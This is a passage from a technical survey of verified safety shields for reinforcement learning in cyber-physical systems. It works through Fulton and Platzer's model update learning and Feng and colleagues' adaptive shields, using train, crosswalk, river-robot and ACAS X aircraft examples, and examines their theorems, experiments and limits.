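M is the set of models still under consideration, and MM_m and CM_m are the model monitor and controller monitor of model m. As before, any learning algorithm can supply `choose` and `update`.

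In this example, the train accelerates at 1 m/s², its controller chooses an action once a second, and the train must stop by the 100 m mark. In the three candidate models, full braking slows the train at 2, 1.5 and 1 m/s² respectively, and the true value is 1.5. Each model uses the acceleration test from the original train theorem, with its own value for the braking rate B.

| Time | Position | Speed | Braking rates in M | May accelerate up to | Action |
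|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2, 1.5, 1 | 29 m | accelerate |
| 1 s | 30.5 m | 11 m/s | 2, 1.5, 1 | 16.5 m | brake |
| 2 s | 40.75 m | 9.5 m/s | 1.5 | 53.25 m | accelerate |
| 3 s | 50.75 m | 10.5 m/s | 1.5 | 44.9 m | brake, stopping at 87.5 m |

At 0 s there is no earlier action to check, so the loop goes straight to line 5. The model with the weakest brakes gives the strictest test, and the train passes it. At 1 s, line 4 deletes nothing, because the models differ only about braking and the train has not braked yet. The models with rates of 2 and 1.5 would allow more acceleration, but the model with a rate of 1 forbids it, so the agent has to brake. After a second of braking, the three models predict speeds of 9, 9.5 and 10 m/s. The sensors measure 9.5 m/s, so line 4 deletes the other two models. The agent may then accelerate at 40.75 m, where the deleted model with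 the weakest brakes would have forbidden it. Deleting the model with the strongest brakes doesn't allow any new actions, since the other two reject every action that it rejects.

With a single model that assumed good brakes, the agent accelerated at 59.25 m because nothing had yet revealed the fault. With several candidates, the same lack of evidence makes the agent cautious, because the pessimistic candidate stays in M until the train brakes. Deletion from M is permanent, so the agent also cannot go back to assuming good brakes after a few seconds of normal acceleration.

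### Changing a model and its proof together

Each candidate model needs a proof, and writing each one by hand would be slow. Fulton and Platzer therefore define a verification-preserving model update, which takes a dL formula and its proof script and returns a new formula with a new script that proves it. The scripts are programs, called tactics, written in KeYmaera X's proof language, Bellerophon. For a car that must not hit an obstacle, the script assumes the initial condition, starts an induction with the invariant "the gap exceeds v²/(2B)", and runs the automatic prover on everything that remains. The prover checks the new script like any other, so if an update is faulty, the proof fails and no false theorem is accepted.

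The guarantee covers only provability. Read literally, the definition would even accept an update that turns every model into a trivial theorem, although Fulton and Platzer intend updates to keep the safety property. No script can establish whether the new equations describe a real car.

Fulton and Platzer describe five updates:

- **Parameter instantiation** replaces symbols such as A and B with measured numbers, in the model and in the script. The three train models above come from one symbolic theorem in this way. An automatic version works out which variables are parameters and which initial conditions constrain them.
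- **Replacing worst-case bounds** makes an overcautious model less strict. It substitutes a series approximation for a crude bound and adds proof steps showing that the approximation errs on the safe side. For instance, a quantity that decays as e^(−t) is at most 1, but it is also at most 1 − t + t²/2. At t = 0.5 the second bound is 0.625, close to the true value of 0.607.
- **Adding a disturbance** puts a bounded error term into the differential equations, then adjusts the controller's tests and the proof to the worst value of that term.
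- **Moving an obstacle** gives equations of motion to a point that the old model treated as fixed. If the point moves in a circle, the new controller keeps clear of the whole circle, and the new script first proves that the point stays on it. The paper prints the equations as x′ = −y, y′ = −x, which describe a hyperbola. A circle needs y′ = x, and the prover would have rejected the misprint.
- **Learning linear dynamics** needs no initial model. From recorded runs and a safety condition, it searches exhaustively for differential equations that fit the data, computes a controller from their solutions, and writes a script that proves the controller safe. It works for a subset of linear equations, those whose solutions stay within a decidable part of real arithmetic.

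After the last update, the controller is certain to be safe if the learned equations are correct, but only past data support those equations.

Engineers would normally apply updates before the machine runs, because computing new models and proofs takes time. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer suggest applying every available update to every model, up to a fixed number of rounds. The designer's original list then doesn't need to include the true model, as long as some sequence of updates leads to it. But the list grows quickly. If all five updates applied to every model, three rounds could turn one model into 156.

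### The safety theorem

If the initial set contains an accurate model, m\*, the theorem guarantees that every state the agent reaches is safe. "Accurate" has the same meaning here as in justified speculative control.

The proof, in the longer version of Fulton and Platzer's paper, shows that m\* never leaves M. The environment obeys m\*'s equations, so m\*'s model monitor accepts every transition and line 4 keeps m\*. Line 5 therefore always includes m\*'s controller monitor, so every cycle is a run of m\*'s `Ctrl; Plant`, which m\*'s theorem covers. The argument doesn't depend on the wrong models, so keeping one too long hurts only performance, but deleting m\* would remove the guarantee.

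The written proof needs some repairs. Its induction hypothesis is only that the current state is safe, but it should be that m\*'s invariant holds. The starting state must also satisfy m\*'s initial condition, which the definitions do not mention. For example, at 70 m and 10 m/s the train satisfies this condition if it brakes at 2 m/s², but not if it brakes at 1.5 m/s². As with justified speculative control, the model monitor must also accept every transition the model allows. A conservative monitor rejects some of these transitions, so it could delete m\* even with perfect sensors.

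Besides an accurate model, the theorem requires that in every state at least one action passes all the controller monitors in force. The train meets this requirement because no candidate puts a test on braking, but other sets of models can violate it. Suppose a car is halfway across a junction, and one candidate has a cyclist pulling out ahead while another has a lorry approaching from the side. The first might allow only braking and the second only driving on, which leaves `avail` empty. The listing has no instruction for this case.

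The two requirements are in tension. A longer list is more likely to contain the true model, but each added model can rule out more actions, and a long enough list may rule out all of them. Even if some action always remains, an agent with many candidate models may have to drive very cautiously until it has eliminated the strictest ones.

### Removing models on purpose

An agent that only pursues reward may never take the action that would expose a wrong model. The active version of the algorithm therefore gives each model a function that predicts the next state. With a fixed probability, called the elimination rate, the agent takes a safe action for which the predictions differ. Two different exact predictions cannot both be right, so the observed next state rules out at least one model.

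By the convergence theorem, if every state offers an action that is safe for all models and distinguishes a wrong model m from m\*, the probability that the agent has deleted m tends to 1. If the condition holds for every wrong model, the set shrinks to m\* alone with probability 1. The proof amounts to counting successes in repeated trials. For example, with two wrong models and a 10% chance per step of removing one, the probability that at least one survives is about 39% after 20 steps and 3% after 50.

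The condition on every state is hard to meet, and even the train example does not meet it. When the train is standing still, all three candidates predict that braking keeps it in place and that accelerating moves it off at 1 m/s². The train has to set off and brake again before the candidates can be told apart, and near the end of the track this may not be allowed.

It would be natural to ask for less, namely that the agent take a model-removing action whenever the current state offers a safe one. Fulton and Platzer call this locally active experimentation and give a counterexample to show that it does not guarantee convergence:

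```
Init:   x ≥ 0  and  t = 0
Ctrl:   (?(t = 0); x := 1)  ∪  (x := 0)
Plant:  {x′ = F, t′ = 1}
Safe:   x ≥ 0
```

The candidates are F = 0, F = 5 and F = x. The agent can set x to 1 only at the very start, but it can set x to 0 at any time. After one unit of time the models predict these values of x:

| Candidate | After x := 1 | After x := 0 |
|---|---|---|
| F = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F = 5 | 6 | 5 |
| F = x | about 2.72 | 0 |

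Suppose F = 0 is the correct model. If the agent begins with `x := 0`, it rules out F = 5, which counts as a successful experiment. But time has advanced, `x := 1` is no longer available, and the two remaining models agree about everything the agent can still do. Starting with `x := 1` would have distinguished all three. An agent that accepts any useful experiment can therefore lose its only chance to run a better one. The agent remains safe, but it has to respect a wrong model's restrictions for the rest of the run.

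A very broad model causes a similar problem. If the train's list included a model that allows any braking rate between 1 and 2 m/s², observing the train brake at 1.5 m/s² would never contradict it. The agent would always have to drive as if the brakes might be at their weakest.

### Experiments

The main experiment again used cruise control, with the relative acceleration multiplied by an unknown factor p, so that w′ = p·a. The simulator picked a random p for each episode and kept it constant throughout. Fulton and Platzer produced the candidate models by adding p as a disturbance and then instantiating it. They trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps.

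Model update learning never entered an unsafe state, as the theorem predicts when the true p is among the candidates. It had 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control, which implies that the older method crashed 204 times, and it collected substantially more reward. The 204 crashes show how badly a shield can perform when its one model is wrong. They do not show how much deleting models contributes, because a single model that assumed the worst possible p throughout would also have avoided every crash. Fulton and Platzer do not report how that model's reward compares with that of model update learning, which would have measured what the agent gains by ruling models out.

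In another task, a car first crosses an intersection with another car in it and then passes a crosswalk. A pedestrian beside the road may stay on the pavement indefinitely or step into the crosswalk anywhere along its width. Each part of the trip has its own models, and the agent restores the full initial set after each part. This is safe if every state in which one part can end is a safe starting state for any part that can follow. The paper presents the task as a demonstration and gives no crash counts or rewards for it.

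The crosswalk example also shows that an agent can sometimes do little to speed up the elimination of candidate models. A pedestrian who stays on the pavement fits both the model in which she crosses and the one in which she doesn't, until she has passed the far edge of the crosswalk. If nothing the car does affects when she decides, the car can't take an action to tell the models apart and has to stay prepared for her to step out.

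Both experiments ran in Python on a conservative discretisation of the hybrid models. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from the C code that ModelPlex generates. The KeYmaera X proofs cover neither the discretisation nor the translation. Fulton and Platzer chose this approach for convenience and point out that a verified compiler for dL models would avoid both steps.

### Noise and missing models

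The theorem assumes that the agent reads the state exactly. Suppose the speed sensor shows 9.52 m/s instead of 9.5 after the first second of braking. None of the three train models predicts 9.52, so an exact monitor rejects all of them and M becomes empty. Line 5 then allows every action, because a condition on "every m in M" is trivially true when M has no members. In justified speculative control, a false alarm lifts the restrictions on the agent only until the monitor holds again. Here a deleted model stays deleted unless the designer restores the set between tasks, so one bad reading can remove the shield for the rest of the run.

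A less obvious failure is that a tolerant monitor can lead the agent to delete the true model. Suppose a model is kept only if the measured speed is within 0.2 m/s of its prediction, and the sensor reads 9.2 m/s when the true speed is 9.5 m/s. The agent then deletes the true model and keeps the one with a braking rate of 2. After that, it behaves like the train with the single wrong model, which accelerated too late and overran by 10 m.

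Monitors that account for sensor error reduce the problem. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, assume that every reading lies within a known distance Δ of the true value. Their monitor accepts two successive readings if some pair of true values within Δ of them fits the model. Because each reading can be off by up to Δ, the monitor has to tolerate a mismatch of up to 2Δ. One second of braking is certain to distinguish a rate of 1.5 m/s² from a rate of 2 m/s² only if the speed sensor's error is below 0.125 m/s. The controller also needs a margin, because the invariant has to hold for every true value consistent with the reading.

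Checking only successive pairs of readings can miss slow drift. After n steps, the true value can be up to 2Δ(n + 1) away from the model's prediction without raising an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add an estimator that carries bounds forward from all earlier readings. But their proofs concern a single model and a fallback action, and Fulton and Platzer's theorem does not include these monitors.

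A monitor also needs to be far more accurate if its alarms permanently delete a model than if they only trigger a fallback. In Mitsch and Platzer's train simulations with a noisy sensor, the monitor classified about 98% of normal steps as normal. A shield that brakes on the other 2% loses a little time. If each step of a 100-step episode had an independent 2% chance of deleting the true model, that model would remain at the end of the episode only 13% of the time.

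Even with perfect sensors, all the candidate models may be wrong. Suppose ice cuts the train's braking to 0.8 m/s², below the rate in all three candidates. The agent is at 29 m, moving at 10 m/s, and accelerates, as every model permits. A second later it is at 39.5 m and moving at 11 m/s. Even if it brakes from then on, it stops at about 115 m. The first reading after it starts to brake contradicts all three models, but by then it is too late. *Safe AI for CPS* suggests falling back on an unverified model once M is empty, but only as a last resort. For this train, continuing to brake would at least limit the damage. Platzer (2019) acknowledges in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that "no amount of analysis will make the system safe" if all the assumptions are completely wrong.

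More commonly, the true value lies between two candidates. If a train brakes at 1.7 m/s², accurate measurements will rule out candidate rates of 1, 1.5 and 2. The designer can widen each candidate into a band, for example 0.75 to 1.25, 1.25 to 1.75 and 1.75 to 2.25, so that together they cover every rate in the range. The controller must then be more cautious, because each test has to assume the lowest rate in its band. At 10 m/s, while all three candidates remain possible, the train has to stop accelerating at about 9 m instead of 29 m. Once only the middle band is left, the limit is about 41 m, compared with about 54 m for a model with the exact rate of 1.7. Narrower bands recover some of that distance but require more models, and more precise sensors to tell them apart. Feng and colleagues later replaced the finite list with bounds on the unknown quantity, which the agent tightens from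 noisy measurements while it runs.

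## Trains and aircraft: shields that measure unknown quantities as they run

The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues use a single model in which the unknown quantity, such as a braking rate, is a symbol. The controller relies on a bound for that quantity, such as "the brakes achieve at least 1.5 m/s²", and a proof in KeYmaera X covers every value the bound can take. While the machine runs, a program tightens the bound using noisy measurements, and the same proof still applies. A finite list of candidate models would either leave gaps or have to widen each candidate into a band, because a braking rate can take any value in a range.

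### One proof for every bound

Suppose the train from the first section brakes at 2 m/s², but its designers can guarantee only 1.5 m/s². The acceleration test must then use 1.5. By that figure, after a second of acceleration from 10 m/s, the train would need 121/3, or about 40.3 m, to stop instead of 30.25 m. If the track ends at 100 m, the last point at which the train may accelerate moves back from 59.25 m to about 49.2 m. Measuring the braking as the train runs can recover some of those ten metres.

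Feng and colleagues use a more general train model. The driver commands an acceleration u between −B and A, and the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown.

```
Unknown:    θ, φ   with θ > 0
Bounds:     θ_lo ≤ θ ≤ θ_hi   and   φ ≤ φ_hi
Ctrl:       u := *;  ?(−B ≤ u ≤ A);
            ?(x + vT + cT²/2 + (v + cT)²/(2b) ≤ e)
                with c = θ_hi·u + φ_hi  and  b = θ_lo·B − φ_hi
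Plant:      t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = θu + φ, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}
Safe:       x ≤ e
Invariant:  b > 0  and  x + v²/(2b) ≤ e
Readings:   ω = θu + φ − η,  with η normal, mean 0, standard deviation σ
```

The plant contains the true θ and φ. The controller can't use them, so it uses the three bounds instead. The value b is the braking rate that the bounds guarantee, and c is meant to be the highest acceleration that the command u could cause. With B = 2, θ_lo = 0.75 and φ_hi = 0, b is 1.5, as in the simple example.

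When θ_lo rises or φ_hi falls, b grows and the invariant becomes easier to satisfy. Feng and colleagues require every specification to ensure that a tighter bound never makes the invariant stricter. Otherwise, a new measurement could put the train outside the invariant even though the train had not moved, and the proof would no longer guarantee a safe action.

### What KeYmaera X has to prove

A compiler turns the specification into a shield and a set of dL formulas that someone has to prove. Three of the conditions are familiar from the original train, except that they now assume that the bounds are true: the invariant implies Safe, every run of `Ctrl; Plant` preserves the invariant, and at least one action always passes the controller's tests. Two more are new:

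- Tightening a bound never makes the invariant false.
- Every rule for computing a bound from readings is correct.

None of these formulas contains a probability. In the formulas about readings, the noise η is an ordinary unknown number, and the bound they give would be correct if one could add the true η to the reading. Statistics are needed only when the program has to replace η with a number.

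In the train specification as printed, `Ctrl; Plant` does not always preserve the invariant. Its test uses θ_hi·u for every command, which overestimates acceleration when u is positive but also overestimates braking when u is negative. Suppose θ lies between 0.75 and 1.25, φ = 0 and B = 2. The train is at 66 m, moving at 10 m/s, and the agent commands u = −1.2. The test uses a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², calculates that the train can still stop at 99.3 m, and accepts the command. If θ is really 0.75, the train slows at only 0.9 m/s² during the next second and can't stop before about 103 m, even with full braking after that. Using θ_lo for negative commands fixes the test. The specification is an introductory example and not one of the four case studies for which Feng and colleagues report proofs, so the prover would not have caught the error.

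### From noisy readings to a bound

Return to the simple train with an unknown braking rate β. Each second of braking gives one reading r = β + η, where η is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The statement

`β ≥ r − zσ`

is false exactly when η > zσ. To make the probability of that equal to some small ε, one sets z = √2 · erf⁻¹(1 − 2ε), where erf is the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. For ε = 10⁻⁷, z is about 5.2.

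If σ is 0.1 m/s², a single sensor reading of 2.0 m/s² gives a bound of 1.48 m/s². This is weaker than the 1.5 m/s² that the designers already guarantee, so the shield keeps the old value.

Averaging helps. Take weights λᵢ that are nonnegative and add up to 1. The weighted average of the readings is β + Σλᵢηᵢ. If the errors are independent, the last sum is again normal, with standard deviation σ√(Σλᵢ²), so with probability at least 1 − ε

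`β ≥ Σλᵢrᵢ − zσ√(Σλᵢ²)`

With equal weights, the margin is zσ/√n. The table's values are for readings that average exactly 2.0 and a train moving at 10 m/s.

| Readings averaged | Bound on the braking rate | May accelerate up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.50 m/s² | 49.2 m |
| 4 | 1.74 m/s² | 54.7 m |
| 25 | 1.90 m/s² | 57.6 m |
| 100 | 1.95 m/s² | 58.4 m |
| rate known exactly | 2.00 m/s² | 59.25 m |

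Four seconds of braking recover more than half of the lost distance, much more than accepting a higher risk does. With 25 readings, raising ε from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ moves the limit by only about half a metre, because z falls only from 5.2 to 3.7.

In the general train, one reading can't separate θ from φ. The bounds on θ therefore come from taking two readings under different commands and dividing the difference between the readings by the difference between the commands. Dividing by a larger difference shrinks the noise more, so a mixture of hard braking and strong acceleration gives the tightest bounds on θ.

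### A slope that changes along the track

The framework also handles unknown functions. On a hilly line, gravity adds an acceleration f(x) that depends on the position x. The designers don't know f, but they assume that it never exceeds F and changes by at most k per metre.

A bound on f(x) goes out of date as soon as the train moves. The model therefore includes a variable y, an upper bound on f at the train's current position, which grows according to y′ = kv. Since f can't rise faster than that along the track, y remains a valid bound between measurements. A new measurement lowers y if it gives a tighter bound.

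The invariant uses both limits. In one of the simulations, B is 4 m/s², F is 3 m/s², k is 0.0025 per second squared and the train starts at 30 m/s. The global limit F guarantees a braking rate of only 1 m/s², which means a stopping distance of 450 m. If a measurement shows that f is at most 0.5 m/s² where the train is, then f can't exceed 0.5 + 0.0025 · 450 = 1.625 m/s² within the next 450 m. The brakes therefore achieve at least 2.375 m/s², and the train stops within about 190 m. Repeating the argument with 190 m in place of 450 m would give about 149 m, but the invariant uses only the first round.

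Old readings are still useful here, at a discount. A reading from position xᵢ gives f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ, so each metre travelled since the reading adds k to the bound. This makes it harder to decide which readings to average. Feng and colleagues tested two settings, one where the slope can change quickly and the sensor is precise (k = 0.002, σ = 0.001 m/s²) and one where it changes slowly and the sensor is noisy (k = 0.00001, σ = 1 m/s²). For a train that takes one reading per second at 30 m/s and allows an error probability of 10⁻⁷, these are the margins that the formula adds to the readings:

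| Setting | Newest reading only | Average of the last 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly changing slope, precise sensor | 0.005 m/s² | 0.57 m/s² |
| Slowly changing slope, noisy sensor | 5.2 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |

Averaging makes the bound a hundred times looser in the first setting. In the second, a single reading is useless because its margin is more than twice the global limit of 2.5 m/s².

In the experiments, a hand-written rule that used the available readings at every step earned an average return of 9.6 in the first setting and 6.4 in the second. A rule that used them every 20 steps earned 8.5 and 8.7. Feng and colleagues also let the agent learn when to use its readings, and it earned 9.1 in both settings. They describe the learned rule as matching the best hand-written one in each case, though it did slightly worse in the first setting. Neither hand-written rule did as well in both.

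### The safety budget

Every statistical bound can be wrong with some probability ε, so a shield that keeps issuing bounds will eventually issue a wrong one. The shield therefore starts with a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers tolerate. It subtracts the ε of each new statistical bound before it processes the readings, and does not add it back if the new bound turns out to be no tighter than the old one. If too little budget remains, the shield skips the calculation. Bounds that follow by logic alone, such as f(x) ≤ F, use none of the budget.

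The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. The chance that the shield ever relies on a wrong bound is therefore at most the budget. Once the budget is used up, the agent keeps its current bounds and remains as safe as before, but can't learn anything more about the plant.

The inference policy is the part of the agent that decides which readings to combine, with what weights and at what ε. It can be an unverified neural network, because every choice open to it leads to a valid bound, but only if it has no access to the measured values. It may use information about where and when readings are available, but it has to commit to its choice before the shield evaluates them. Suppose it could compare 25 readings, each with an error probability of 1%, and keep the most favourable one. The probability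 that at least one is misleading is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, and the policy would pick that reading. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, where a researcher runs many tests and reports the one that worked.

The shield deletes readings after use because reusing them in a later control cycle could lead to the same mistake less directly. The agent can see the current bounds and the state of the train, which both depend on readings that the shield has already used. If the bound on the braking rate jumps to 1.9, the last batch was evidently favourable, and an agent that could use that batch again would be choosing it for its noise. Within a single cycle, the same reading may support several bounds, because the inference policy makes all its choices before any result is visible.

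Deleting readings widens the margin. If the train uses its 25 braking readings in five batches of five and divides a budget of 10⁻⁷ equally among the batches, each batch has a margin of about 0.25 m/s². If it waits and uses all 25 at once, the margin is 0.10 m/s², but the train has to drive cautiously until then.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.4 of Feng and colleagues applies when the run starts in a state that satisfies the assumptions, the initial bounds and the invariant, and the environment is what they call compatible. For a safety budget ε, every state of the run, however long, then satisfies Safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

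To prove this, they call a state consistent if the invariant and all current bounds are true in it. In each cycle, calculating new bounds breaks consistency with a probability of at most the budget spent in that cycle. If the bounds are true, the proved controller and plant preserve the invariant with certainty. Summed over all cycles, the probability of losing consistency is therefore at most ε.

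An environment is compatible if two conditions hold. First, whenever the invariant and the bounds are true and an action passes the controller's tests, the environment must respond as the plant formula allows for the true values of the unknowns. Second, the readings must have exactly the distribution that the specification states, with independent errors. The first condition is weaker than the accuracy condition for justified speculative control, which also covered states outside the invariant.

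The second condition is new, and small errors in it matter a great deal. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a margin of 5.2 standard deviations is really 2.6, and the error probability rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 0.5%. A sensor that always reads 0.1 m/s² too high is worse, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all readings share. With 100 readings, the train's margin is only 0.05 m/s², so the bound would almost certainly be wrong and the theorem would no longer apply. The damage in this example is limited, since the train would overestimate its braking by about 0.05 m/s² and overrun by less than a metre.

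The unknowns also have to behave as specified. If θ is a constant in the model, brakes that weaken as they heat up violate the first condition, and the shield will overestimate the braking rate from readings taken when the brakes were cold. The designers could model the braking rate as a function with a limited rate of change, as they do for the slope, but only if they foresee the need. The algorithm has no model monitor, so it doesn't check whether the plant still fits the formula.

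Gaussian processes are a common alternative for learning unknown dynamics. They encode assumptions about the unknown function in a prior distribution, and Feng and colleagues object that experiments can hardly validate such assumptions. Limits such as F and k are easier to interpret, and a railway engineer could check them against a survey of the line. The tail of a noise distribution is harder to check. Confirming directly that errors beyond 5.2 standard deviations occur once in ten million readings would take well over ten million readings.

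### Adding up the risk over many episodes

A budget applies to one run. If each training episode takes place in a new environment, the shield starts again with loose bounds and a fresh budget, and the risks add up across episodes. Feng and colleagues gave each episode a budget of 10⁻⁷ in three of their four tasks and trained for 400,000 steps.

A train episode lasts at most 100 steps, so 400,000 steps of training contain at least 4,000 episodes, which together carry a crash risk of 0.04%. The aircraft task has about 10,000 episodes of 40 steps, for a total risk of 0.1%. Some episodes end early, which raises the number of episodes, but 400,000 steps can't contain more than 400,000 episodes, so the risk of any crash during training is below 4% in every case. In regular service, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would face a crash risk of up to 0.1% a day and 36.5% a year.

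Three training runs of 10,000 flights without a crash cannot confirm a risk of 10⁻⁷, because they are also compatible with a crash rate of one in 10,000, which is a thousand times higher. The evidence for the 10⁻⁷ figure is the theorem and whatever evidence there is that its conditions hold.

On the slowly changing track with the noisy sensor, the shielded agent with a budget of 0.1 per episode crashed an average of 124 times during training, compared with 94 times for an agent without a shield. The theorem allows for 400 or more crashes at that budget. With a budget of 0.001 there was one crash in three training runs, and at 10⁻⁵ and below there were none.

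### Four simulated tasks

The first task, Sisyphean Train, uses one fixed hilly line. Training lasts 80,000 steps, with a total budget of 10⁻³. Versatile Train gives the agent a new line in each episode, in the two settings described above. In Crossing the River, a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge in the dark. In Revisiting ACAS X, an aircraft has to avoid another one. Each task has an agent without a shield, one with the adaptive shield and one with a non-adaptive shield, whose bounds stay at their initial values. To make the comparison fair, the two agents without the adaptive shield also receive the measured bounds. The numbers are averages over three training runs, each followed by 10,000 test steps.

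| Task | Return: unshielded | Return: adaptive | Return: non-adaptive | Unshielded crashes in training | Unshielded crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Versatile Train, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Versatile Train, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Crossing the River | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
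| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither the adaptive nor the non-adaptive shielded agent crashed in any task, in training or in testing, so the case for adaptivity depends on the returns. On the trains, the adaptive shield recovers between 54% and 89% of the return that the non-adaptive shield loses. For the aircraft it recovers about 95%, and in the river task the adaptive and unshielded agents' returns are within each other's standard deviations. The returns measure more than how well the agent drives or flies, because Versatile Train also gives a small bonus for unspent budget and the aircraft task gives one for recognising a cooperative intruder.

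In Sisyphean Train, the sensor error is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s². There is no simple formula for the tail of a weighted sum of such errors, so the shield uses a general inequality. The agent averages 20 readings at a time, which uses roughly 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the budget. For that share of the budget, Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a margin of about 77 m/s², and the agent that used it did no better than the non-adaptive one. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the fact that the errors are bounded, gives about 0.37 m/s². This is still more than 0.3, the largest error a single reading can have, so in this task one nearby reading with a margin of 0.3 would have given a tighter bound without using any of the budget. The Hoeffding agent never crashed even with a budget of 1, at which the theorem guarantees nothing, because its margin was still at least seven times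 the standard deviation of the average.

In the river example, the unknown is in the safety condition: the robot may cross x = 0 only at the bridge. The bridge is 2 m wide, and the robot can measure the bridge's position only from within 5 m and with the lamp on, which reduces its reward. The non-adaptive agent can never be sure enough to cross, and its return of −5.0 equals the return from waiting 50 steps with the lamp off. Without being programmed to search, the adaptive agent learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp, walk along the bank until it found the bridge, and then use budget to cross. This search improves its return because the shield allows crossing only after a measurement.

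Under the river specification printed in the paper, a robot standing at x = 0 could step off the side of the bridge, because any sideways speed is allowed as long as the robot doesn't move towards or away from the far bank. The version Feng and colleagues list among their proof obligations adds a test for this case.

Many verification projects have studied ACAS X, an airborne collision avoidance system. In the aircraft task, the proof covers a shield around the agent, whereas other projects have tried to prove properties of a collision-avoidance network itself. Two aircraft approach each other in a vertical plane and meet after 40 seconds. The agent controls its vertical acceleration, up to 3 m/s² either way, and must be far enough above or below the intruder when they meet. The appendix gives the required separation as 500 m in one place and 200 m in another.

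An intruder that complies with the ACAS rules never accelerates downwards if it starts above the agent, and never accelerates upwards if it starts below. A non-compliant intruder may do anything within its physical limits. Suppose the intruder is in level flight 300 m above the agent's original altitude, 30 seconds before the aircraft meet. If it is compliant, it will end up at 300 m or higher, but if it isn't, the shield has to allow for a descent of up to 3 · 30²/2 = 1,350 m. The invariant requires that the agent can still get above the intruder's highest possible position or below its lowest one by the time they meet, so recognising a compliant intruder makes a gentler manoeuvre possible.

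The agent gets evidence of compliance from a radio call after 5 seconds and from an analysis of the intruder's path after 10 seconds. Each wrongly indicates compliance with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the allowed error probability is 10⁻⁷, one positive signal is a thousand times too risky, but two independent ones have a joint error probability of 10⁻⁸, which is within the limit.

The safety argument depends on the two errors being independent. A pilot who promises over the radio to comply, flies level for ten seconds and then descends would produce both signals in error. If the two errors always occurred together, the error probability would be 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the budget for the whole flight. The simulator draws the errors independently, so it can't reveal this problem. It also departs slightly from the specification by missing a compliant intruder's signal 10% of the time, but this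 is harmless because the shield relies only on positive signals.

The unshielded agent crashed in roughly a tenth of its flights in both training and testing, even though it lost 30 points for each crash and gained 10 for each success.

All four tasks are simulations that Feng and colleagues built to match the model families in the specifications. Apart from the missed signals, the noise has the stated distribution, and the unknowns stay within the stated limits. For the trains, they stay well within those limits. The assumed limits on the slope and its rate of change are both about two-thirds higher than the true maxima if the hill heights are in kilometres. If the heights are in metres, as printed, the lines are practically flat. The simulated intruders keep one acceleration for the whole flight, so the agent was never tested against the adversary that the shield guards against. None of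 the experiments tested a shield with a wrong plant formula or a miscalibrated sensor.

### Cost in computing time and in proofs

Running the shield took 2.5% to 14.3% of the training time, or 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step in unoptimised Python. Nearly all of that time went into calculating bounds.

The four case studies have 32 proof obligations in total, counting those shared by the two train tasks once. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with a trivial hint, such as the value for one variable. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove the rest in under an hour, and KeYmaera X rechecks all the proofs in about two minutes on a laptop. The hardest obligation is to prove that the hilly train's invariant still holds after a control cycle. These times don't include devising a suitable invariant and specification.

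### Later work

*Publications by André Platzer* lists his group's papers into 2026. Judging by the titles, none is a direct sequel to adaptive shielding, but several deal with the human effort that adaptive shielding requires. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used large language models to guide the proofs of five hybrid systems that were beyond earlier automatic methods. The method verified all five and also found the control solution for four. As with Fulton and Platzer's model updates, the prover rejects any faulty proof. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) connects formal proofs of control envelopes with reachability analysis, which computes the set of states a machine can reach. Feng and colleagues had named that combination as future work.

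Other groups have built adaptive shields without a theorem prover. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, start from an approximate model and make the shield more cautious where the robot's behaviour departs from that model. They tested this on a real Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, which learned with little human intervention. Feng and colleagues lack this kind of evidence, since their shields have only been tested on plants designed to fit the model. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also estimates hidden quantities while the agent runs, but it uses a learned estimator instead of proved inference rules.

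Work from 2026 on finite models pursues a similar aim by estimating transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under the worst probabilities compatible with the samples. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations in most environments as a shield given the true probabilities. In an aircraft task, the agent with the adaptive shield earned slightly more reward than the agent whose shield had the true probabilities, by flying with slightly more risk.

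These methods estimate quantities inside a model whose form someone has already chosen. For hybrid systems, someone still has to write down the differential equations. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a complex task that traditionally needs human expertise and becomes a bottleneck. An adaptive shield can measure θ and φ, but if the train's response isn't of the form θu + φ, more measurements won't help.

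## Learning from images: proofs that depend on object detection

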